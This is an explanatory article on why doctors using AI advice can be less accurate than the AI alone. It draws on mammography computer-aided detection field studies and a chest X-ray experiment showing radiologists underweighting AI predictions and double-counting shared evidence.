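# Doctors working with AI: why the pair can be less accurate than the AI alone

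## What it means for a doctor with an AI to do worse than the AI

Most medical AI advises a doctor, who makes the final decision. A program may outline a suspicious area on a mammogram, estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, or list likely diagnoses for a written case. In many experiments, doctors with this help are at least about as accurate as doctors without it, but less accurate than the program alone. The usual argument for having a doctor decide is that the doctor will catch the program's mistakes. If doctors did that and left the program's good answers alone, the two together would be more accurate than either.

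In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written patient cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76%, about the same as the 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. These scores are points on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, not shares of patients correctly diagnosed.

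### Three scores, and two things one might mean by success

A study of this problem needs three scores, taken on comparable cases and marked in the same way. The first is for the unassisted doctor, who works with the usual resources but no AI. The second is for the AI alone, whose answers are scored without any doctor changing them. The third is for the assisted doctor, who sees the AI's advice before deciding. "The pair" is short for the assisted doctor, though the name can mislead because the doctor alone makes the final decision.

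Augmentation means that the assisted doctor does better than the unassisted doctor. Complementarity means that the assisted doctor does better than both the unassisted doctor and the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) uses the term "complementary team performance" for this stricter standard, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it "human-AI synergy". If doctors get 70% of cases right unaided, the AI gets 85%, and the assisted doctors get 80%, there is augmentation without complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average across the 106 experiments they pooled.

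Whether augmentation or complementarity matters depends on what a hospital is free to choose. If law, ethics or safety rules out using an AI without a doctor, the only question is whether the doctor should have the AI, and augmentation is the relevant test. Vaccaro and colleagues grant this, but add that most people who talk about the promise of such systems assume the pair will do better than either the doctor or the AI alone, since otherwise one could use the better of the two. Complementarity is therefore the relevant test for a narrower question, which is whether letting the doctor change the AI's answers makes them more accurate.

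The test for complementarity is crude in some respects. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is purely relative, so a bad doctor and a bad AI can pass it by being slightly more accurate together than either is alone. It also ignores how large the gain is and how much of the doctor's time it takes. Researchers can apply the test only after a biopsy or some other reference standard has shown who was right, so a doctor can't tell during a clinic whether complementarity is happening.

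### Two kinds of error that accuracy adds together

Accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly, so it counts missed disease and false alarms together. In medicine, the two errors are usually measured separately. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a doctor or program correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. The distinction matters most when disease is rare. If 5 people in 1,000 have a cancer, a program that clears everybody is 99.5% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

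The distinction also complicates the comparison between a doctor using an AI and the AI alone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. An AI with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80 of the ill and clears 810 of the healthy, making 890 correct decisions. A doctor using the AI, with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, flags 90 of the ill and clears 765 of the healthy, making 855 correct decisions. The doctor makes 35 fewer correct decisions than the AI, but finds ten more ill patients and raises 45 more false alarms. Whether that is a worse result depends on the disease and on what follows a false alarm, so it can't be judged from accuracy alone.

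### Ways to take advice badly

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or discounting correct advice. Both terms describe what a doctor does, and researchers try to distinguish them from trust, which is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review experiments on the subject and stress that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as a doctor with a full waiting room might. So asking doctors how much they trust a program is a poor substitute for recording what they do with its answers.

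Over-reliance and under-reliance are easiest to count when the doctor commits to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses dengue screening as an example, sorts disagreements by who was right and whether the doctor then switched. If the doctor was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first answer is correct and switching is over-reliance. If the doctor was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct and keeping the first answer is a form of under-reliance. When the two agreed from the start, reliance can't be observed, because the doctor might have given the same final answer without the AI.

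Trust calibration means matching how far one relies on advice to how likely that advice is to be right. This takes some ability to tell which answers are more likely to be right, as well as the right overall level of trust. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider yes-or-no decisions where an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, the 70% they follow is a random selection. They accept 70% of the right answers (49% of all cases) and overturn 30% of the wrong ones (9% of all cases), so they are right in 58% of cases. Always following the AI would have made them right in 70%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person tells the cases apart.

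### The arithmetic of spoiling and repairing

A doctor with the final say can change the AI's score in only two ways: by spoiling a right answer, which means replacing it with a wrong one, or by repairing a wrong answer. Write *a* for the probability that the AI is right, *s* for the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils, and *r* for the share of its wrong answers that the doctor repairs. The AI's right answers that survive make up *a*(1 − *s*) of all cases, and the repaired ones make up (1 − *a*)*r*. So

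accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*r* − *as*, the repairs minus the spoils. The pair beats the AI when this is positive, which (as long as *s* is not zero) is the same as saying

*r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. Schoeffer and colleagues count overrides and reach the same condition, that the person improves on the AI only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

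In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees 1,000 cases with an AI's advice, changes 10% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones and corrects 40% of its wrong answers. This doctor seems fairly discerning, since they are four times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to change a given right one to a wrong one. If the AI is 90% accurate, the doctor changes 90 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 40 of its 100 wrong answers. The pair gets 850 cases right, 50 fewer than the AI alone. If the AI is 75% accurate, the same behaviour loses 75 of 750 right answers and corrects 100 of 250 wrong ones, so the pair gets 775 right, 25 more than the AI alone.

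| AI alone: right answers in 1,000 | Spoiled (10%) | Repaired (40%) | Pair: right answers | *r*/*s* needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 75 | 100 | 775 | above 3 |
| 800 | 80 | 80 | 800 | above 4 |
| 900 | 90 | 40 | 850 | above 9 |
| 950 | 95 | 20 | 875 | above 19 |

The doctor is equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones in every row of the table. But as the AI improves, it leaves the doctor fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To break even with an AI that is 80% accurate, the doctor must be four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95% accuracy, the doctor must be nineteen times as likely. The pair's score still rises down the table, so doctors can get better results from a better AI while falling further behind it.

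A doctor who disagrees with a good AI too often cannot be more accurate than it. An AI that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A doctor who overrides it 200 times can correct at most those 100 errors, so at least 100 of the overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the best possible outcome is a tie. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule that a person must follow the AI in more than 2*a* − 1 of cases, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, to have any chance of beating it. That is 40% of cases for an AI that is 70% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. Following the AI that often doesn't guarantee a better result. The invented doctor above overrides the 90% AI only 130 times and still does worse than it, because 90 of those overrides are mistakes. The same doctor also accepts 60 of the AI's wrong answers. This doctor therefore relies on the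 AI too little in some cases and too much in others, and a general instruction to trust it more (or less) would reduce one problem and increase the other.

This arithmetic makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one. This is true of yes-or-no decisions, but in open-ended diagnosis a doctor can replace the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. The formula still holds if *r* counts only the cases that end up right, but *r* will then probably be smaller. Second, the table holds *s* and *r* fixed as the AI improves, but in practice people adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less reliable automation. A doctor who defers more to a better AI will spoil less and repair less, and the formula alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

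### Where repairs can come from

Suppose that, with the same 75% AI and yes-or-no decisions, the doctor alone would get 725 of the 1,000 cases right: 600 of the 750 that the AI gets right, and 125 of the 250 that it gets wrong. On the AI's other 125 errors, the doctor would have made the same mistake, so the two agree and nothing in their exchange flags the case. If the doctor only ever chooses between the AI's answer and their own first answer, *r* cannot exceed 125 out of 250, and the pair cannot get more than 875 cases right (the 750 the AI gets right, plus the 125 that only the doctor does). Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no rule for choosing between the two answers can exceed this case-by-case ceiling, and proposes it as a stricter benchmark than ordinary complementarity, which requires only more than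 750.

So two equally accurate doctors can differ greatly in how much they help the same AI, depending on whether they make the same mistakes it does. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to turn this into a theorem. They measure how strongly the errors of the human and the machine correlate, and argue that above some threshold, no rule that combines their answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two. Their formula for the threshold is an approximation, which they call exact only for accuracies near chance, so it would be rash to use it to calculate figures for medicine. Still, it seems safe to say that shared errors leave less to gain from working together. It is also plausible, though only a guess, that when an AI improves, it first stops making the easy errors that doctors would have caught. In that case, *r* falls as the required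 ratio rises.

The same invented doctor shows how much a published rate of over-reliance can depend on which cases are counted. Suppose that, after seeing the AI's advice, the doctor gives up 25 of the 125 answers that were right when the AI was wrong, and keeps 75 of the 150 that were wrong when the AI was right. That gives 100 repairs and 75 spoils, which is the 75% row of the table. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and by that measure the doctor over-relies in 25 of 125 cases, or 20%. Counted over all the AI's errors, the doctor ends up with the wrong answer in 150 of 250, or 60%. Both figures are correct, so comparing rates from different studies means little until one has checked which cases each study counts.

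### How much to read into a shortfall

A doctor who does worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone may still have benefited from its advice, and may still have something to offer. With the 90% AI, the pair got 850 of 1,000 cases right. If the same doctor would have got 725 right unaided, the AI's advice added 125 correct decisions per 1,000 patients, and taking it away because the pair got fewer than 900 right would hurt those patients.

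The other conclusion depends on what information the doctor had in the test. Contextual information is what the doctor knows about the patient and the AI does not, such as the clinical history, an earlier operation or the way the patient described the pain. Ferrario, summarising earlier work, lists access to different information as a possible source of complementarity. In the terms used above, it is a source of repairs. If an AI mistakes an old scar on a chest X-ray for a tumour, a doctor who has read that the patient had tuberculosis twenty years ago can correct the error. A doctor in an experiment that supplies only the image has to judge the shadow by eye, which the AI may well do better. That doctor can still spoil the AI's answers but lacks one of the best reasons for changing them.

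In written cases, somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which findings to record. Goh and colleagues call their own trial "acontextual" for reasons like this, and warn against taking it as support for AI diagnosis without a physician. Whether doctors with the full history would beat the AI has to be measured. Giving the history to the doctor alone tests whether knowledge the AI lacks produces enough repairs to offset the spoils. Giving it to the AI as well may raise *a*, which would make it harder for the doctor's corrections to improve on the AI.

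## Breast screening with computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

Breast screening gave researchers an early chance to study a medical decision aid on a large scale in everyday practice. A radiologist looks at mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) from women without symptoms and decides whom to recall for further tests. Only about five in a thousand of these women have cancer, so the radiologist can easily overlook a case. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software was meant to catch such oversights by analysing the same images and marking spots that might be cancer.

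Radiologists were told to examine the images in the normal way first and only then look at the marks. The software gave no opinion on whether to recall the woman. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) stress that its makers designed it to help readers detect suspicious signs, not interpret them. They studied R2 Technology's ImageChecker, which placed about two marks on each woman's set of images.

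Nearly all the marks are false because nearly all the women are healthy. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, calculate how many false marks there would be for each extra cancer found, using the most optimistic view, that CAD helps radiologists find 20% more cancers. Radiologists would then find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women screened. To find it, they would have to act on one true mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones.

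### Early results and fast adoption

The early studies were encouraging. A 2004 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, described software that correctly marked 71% of the cancers two readers had missed on mammograms taken at least a year before diagnosis. In Texas, Timothy Freer followed 12,860 women through routine screening and reported that computer-aided detection led to 20% more cancers being found, with no adverse effect on recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*.

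Neither kind of study measured exactly how much the software would help in a clinic. When the software marks a missed cancer, the radiologist still has to pick out that mark from the false ones. In Freer's design, the radiologist recorded a decision without the software, then looked at the marks and decided again. This counts every cancer added at the second look as a gain from the software. The design cannot show whether radiologists search less carefully the first time because they know the marks are coming.

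There were also early signs that CAD increased false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers had been found between screening rounds. With CAD, the radiologists flagged 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, compared with 16.9%. If the same changes held in ordinary screening, with five cancers per 1,000 women, radiologists using CAD would find an average of 0.5 more cancers and raise about 70 more false alarms per 1,000 women.

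The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, but radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

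### Two studies of everyday practice

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first of the two main field studies in 2007, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used records from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, covering more than 222,000 women, as AuntMinnie reported in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after adoption.

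After the seven facilities adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this difference could easily be due to chance because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's group estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. That cancer might be a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

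The facilities chose for themselves whether to adopt CAD, so something else may have changed at the same time. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, passing the 11.2% at facilities that never adopted CAD, so a drift back towards the average probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing. By contrast, a 2008 study by Gromet reported higher sensitivity for a single reader using CAD with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

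Fenton's data came from the early years of CAD, when radiologists were still getting used to it and mostly read film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. They found no improvement with CAD in sensitivity, specificity or the overall number of cancers detected. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

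They also looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. This removes the objection that the radiologists who used CAD might have been worse at the job.

| Comparison | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's seven facilities, before and after | 90.2% | 87.2% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
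| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 91.4% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who did both | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.6% | 83.3% |

The fall in sensitivity in the last row is statistically significant and worrying, since CAD was meant to prevent missed cancers. But Lehman and colleagues warn that it comes from a subgroup and should be interpreted with caution. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include roughly 230 cancers at the study's average rate. They also worked at different sites with and without the software, and may have seen different kinds of patients. The evidence that CAD brought no benefit is much stronger than the evidence that it caused radiologists to miss cancers. Fenton thought the finding of no benefit was firm enough to call on Congress to end Medicare's payments for CAD, as MDedge reported.

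### Cancers the software left unmarked

Experiments in Britain are a reason to take the possible harm seriously. In the original trial, 50 radiologists and other trained film readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with ImageChecker and once without. The software made no significant difference on average. But it had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

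Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases containing 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had placed no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty readers from the trial read the new cases with the software's output and recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cases were very hard, so they gave the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the cancers.

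The gap was widest for the nine unmarked cancers. Readers with CAD recalled them 21% of the time, and readers without it 46%. The figures were 53% and 66% for cancers marked in the wrong place, and 81% and 90% for correctly marked cancers.

The second group also did nine points better on correctly marked cancers. Correct marks should not make readers worse, so the second group may have been better readers or more inclined to recall women (they also recalled slightly more healthy women). Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. If the nine-point gap reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers. This correction is rough, but the remaining effect is still large.

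The readers had learned in the earlier trial that the software was sensitive, and nobody told them that the new cases were different. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

An American reader study found a smaller effect in the same direction. Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports that radiologists found 37.4% of the cancers that CAD had not marked when they worked without it and 30.1% when they worked with it. For the cancers that CAD had marked, they found 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. A later mammography experiment, covered by Inside Precision Medicine, tested the tendency more directly by deliberately giving radiologists wrong suggestions.

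### Weaker and stronger readers

The British trial's average result also concealed differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data by scoring each reader's unaided skill as

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. Each cancer's difficulty rating is based on the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

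The 44 weaker readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers when they used CAD, while the six strongest readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult ones. CAD therefore seems to have helped many readers in the trial slightly and hurt a few much more.

The second figure rests on very little data. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 readings, so a loss of 14.5 points is about 13 readings. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they drew the lines between weak and strong readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after seeing where the effects lay. The six readers may also have been partly lucky in their unaided readings, and would have done worse the second time anyway. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, though the correlation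 was close to significant. On this evidence, I think CAD probably affects readers differently, but the size of the loss among strong readers is very uncertain.

### How false marks and missing marks do harm

False marks lower specificity even when radiologists dismiss nearly all of them. Suppose a radiologist screens 1,000 women, almost all of them healthy, and the software adds 2,000 false marks. The radiologist looks again at each marked spot, having already passed over it or judged it harmless. A few now seem doubtful, and the radiologist recalls those women to be safe. If the radiologist correctly dismisses 98.5% of the false marks, the other 1.5% produce 30 extra false alarms, enough to lower specificity by three percentage points. Specificity fell by the same amount at Fenton's seven facilities.

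When the software fails to mark a cancer, it can lower readers' sensitivity in two ways, which Alberdi and colleagues could not distinguish. A reader who sees no marks may search the image less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or the reader may notice something ambiguous but use the detection software as a diagnostic aid, deciding that the feature is harmless because it is unmarked.

This way of reading the marks makes some sense, because the absence of a mark changes the probability of cancer more than a mark does. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that the software marks 45 of the cancers and leaves 27% of healthy women unmarked (the rate in Alberdi's cases). Among the roughly 7,300 women with marks, about 6 in 1,000 have cancer, barely more than the 5 in 1,000 among all women. Among the roughly 2,700 without marks, about 2 in 1,000 have cancer.

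When a reader is hesitating over a faint, difficult sign and most needs help, the lack of a mark is poor evidence that the sign is harmless. In the British trial, the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones.

Whether CAD raises sensitivity overall depends on how these losses compare with the gains from correct marks. Write *m* for the share of cancers that the software marks correctly, *g* for the gain in sensitivity on those cancers, and *l* for the loss on the rest. Sensitivity rises only if

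*m* × *g* > (1 − *m*) × *l*

In the American reader study, *g* was 0.4 percentage points and *l* was 7.3, so the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers to break even.

### A weak program, not a superior one

CAD is an imperfect example of a doctor doing worse than an AI, because the software was poor on its own. At the rate in Alberdi's cases, a clinic that recalled every woman whose mammogram the software marked would have recalled 73% of healthy women. In the British trial, the software correctly marked 75% of cancers, about the same as the average of 76% that unaided readers recalled. Radiologists using CAD were far more accurate than the software alone would have been, but they did no better than radiologists without it.

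Screening programmes now use different systems, such as the one in the Swedish MASAI trial, and the figures for the old software are little guide to their accuracy. Missing marks could still be a problem, because a better program leaves fewer cancers unmarked but also gives readers more reason to trust an unmarked image.

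## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays to read, along with predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. This comes closer to showing what happens when a doctor takes advice from a better diagnostician than studies of computer-aided detection did, because that software was too weak on its own. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. The team first circulated these results in 2023 and published its latest analysis in August 2026.

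The radiologists stated probabilities as well as making yes-or-no decisions, so the researchers could estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and compare it with the optimal weight under probability theory.

### The four conditions

The researchers used the records of 324 past patients with possible chest disease from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. By comparing the four conditions, the researchers could measure the separate effects of the predictions and the history, and whether either made the other more useful.

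The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that academic researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It estimates the probability of various findings from the X-ray alone, and the radiologists knew that it did not use the patient's history. Before starting, they read how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, and they looked at fifty example X-rays with its predictions.

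For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled it out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy patch where the lung should contain air) and an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

Because radiologists vary so much in skill, the researchers had each of them work both with and without the AI. Most of them, 159, read X-rays from 60 patients once each, 15 in each of four conditions. Another 33, from the Vietnamese hospital group VinMec, read X-rays from 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI's predictions and then with them. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare the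 same radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

The participants seem to have worked about as carefully as radiologists do in practice. Their unaided readings were wrong in about 19% of judgements, as often as those of the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

"Wrong" here means disagreeing with a panel of experts. Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. The researchers therefore asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the experts' probability estimates for it averaged above 50%.

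### No average gain from the AI, a small one from the history

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided opinion would have raised this to 0.88.

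The share of radiologists the AI outperforms depends on whose judgment counts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai experts' judgment with the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of radiologists. This standard may make the participants look more accurate than they are, since they could share habits that the experts lack. On the cases where the experts' judgment was clearest, the AI was more accurate than 61% of radiologists. The AI was probably at least as accurate as a typical participant, but the 78% figure is less certain than it seems.

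The table shows how far the radiologists' stated probabilities were from the experts' verdict, and lower numbers are better. The verdict counts as 0% or 100%, so a radiologist who gives 30% to a finding that the experts consider present is 70 points away.

| Average distance from the experts' verdict, in percentage points | Without clinical history | With clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI prediction | 22.6 | 21.7 |
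| With AI prediction | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The radiologists did 0.3 points worse with the AI's predictions than without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate makes an average improvement of more than about half a point unlikely. Under the alternative standards, the effect ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.9. Seeing the predictions brought the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring the AI. They also worked about 4% more slowly with it.

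The clinical history brought the radiologists 0.9 points closer to the experts, an improvement of 4%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks. But the experts had read the same history, so radiologists who read it might agree with them more often even when it misled both groups. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used a standard based on participants who had seen only the X-ray, but that standard has the opposite bias. The true benefit is therefore uncertain, though probably small.

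The history also did not help the radiologists use the AI. If it had helped them recognise the AI's mistakes, the predictions should have been more useful to radiologists with the history than to those without it. The difference was 0.1 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce.

### Where the predictions helped and where they did harm

The average effect was roughly zero because seeing the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. The radiologists' assessments moved closer to the experts' when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%. They moved further away when the prediction was in the middle of the scale, and the radiologists also made more wrong decisions about follow-up in those cases.

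Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided opinion. The AI seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This result calls for more caution, because a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray varies from one reading to the next. A radiologist who gives a healthy chest an unusually low 2% chance of having the finding will probably give a higher figure on another reading, with or without an AI. Some of the apparent harm to confident radiologists could come from this return towards their average. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids the problem, since the prediction for a given X-ray never changes.

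### Giving the AI too little weight

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they do not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among patients with the disease than among those without it. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

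Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and the radiologist sees little sign of it on the X-ray. If such an X-ray is four times as common in healthy patients as in ill ones, its likelihood ratio is 1/4, and the odds of disease fall from 1/9 to 1/36, a probability of about 3%. Suppose also that, among patients whose X-rays look like this to the radiologist, the AI's prediction is nine times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 9, which raises the odds to 9/36, or 1/4, a probability of 20%. If doctors order follow-up whenever the probability is above 15%, this patient should get follow-up.

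A radiologist who distrusts the AI might give its prediction only half the proper weight. On a logarithmic scale, that means replacing 9 with its square root, 3. The odds are then 3/36, or 1/12, and the probability is 8%. The patient gets no follow-up, just as if the radiologist had never seen the prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues used an equation of this kind to describe the radiologists' behaviour:

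log(stated odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, if the AI's likelihood ratio accounted for what the radiologist had already seen. In the version that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight (*b*) of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight (*d*) of 0.88. At a weight of 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 9 has the same effect as a ratio of 1.8 at full weight. With both measured weights, the radiologist in the example would state a probability of about 7%.

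This is the opposite of automation bias, and it does not seem to come from a low opinion of the AI. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

But underweighting cannot explain why some predictions did harm. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but by too little. If the prediction changes their decision, it would have changed an ideal reasoner's decision too. In the example, the radiologist misses a chance to improve but does no worse than without the AI. Underweighting alone would therefore have reduced the average gain without eliminating it.

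### Counting the same evidence twice

The other error is correlation neglect, which is treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues use the broader term "signal dependence neglect". The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so their opinions share a great deal of evidence.

Suppose again that 10% of patients have the disease, but the radiologist now sees a suspicious shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4. That raises the odds from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 31%. The AI also gives a high prediction, which on its own would have a likelihood ratio of 9. A radiologist who treats the two as independent multiplies 1/9 by 4 and by 9 and gets odds of 4, a probability of 80%.

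But the AI may have given a high prediction because of the same shadow. High predictions are common among patients with such a shadow, even healthy ones, so the prediction adds less evidence than it would on its own. In that case, the radiologist who arrived at 80% counted part of the evidence twice. If the prediction multiplies the odds by only 3, they become 4/3, and the correct probability is 57%.

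In this case, underweighting would partly cancel the double counting. With the weights the researchers estimated, the radiologist would state about 46%, which is closer to 57% than 80% is. Giving the AI a low weight is therefore not always a mistake for someone who ignores the overlap. When the researchers fitted a version of the equation that allowed for the overlap, *b* was 0.53, so the radiologists still underweighted the AI, though by less.

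Giving the AI less weight does not cancel out correlation neglect when the neglect moves the radiologist in the wrong direction, because it makes the move smaller without reversing it. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, that the radiologist's reading puts this patient at 50%, and that the AI's prediction is 30%. On its own, the AI's prediction is evidence for the finding, because it is twice the usual rate, and it raises the odds by a factor of 2.4. But an X-ray that looks this suspicious to a radiologist usually gets a prediction higher than 30%. The prediction should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate slightly, and the correct probability might be about 40%. A radiologist who neglects the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading raises the estimate instead, to 71% if they give the prediction full weight and to 56% if they give it the measured weight.

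The radiologists did something like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted the cases by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Observed effect of the AI on distance from the experts |
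|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, possible overshoot | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by share of cases, the gain is 2.4 points and the losses total 2.6, so the average effect is about zero. The sorting relies on the radiologists' unaided readings, so variation between readings may have exaggerated these effects as well. The fitted equation reproduces the pattern of gains and losses but predicts much smaller effects.

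Correlation neglect fit the data best among the explanations the researchers tested, but they did not observe it directly. The equation with correlation neglect scored 3 on a statistical measure of misfit, against 32 and 29 for two versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. The researchers estimated these equations from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI, and had not preregistered this part of the analysis. They also considered whether fear of being sued makes radiologists unwilling to lower a probability. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

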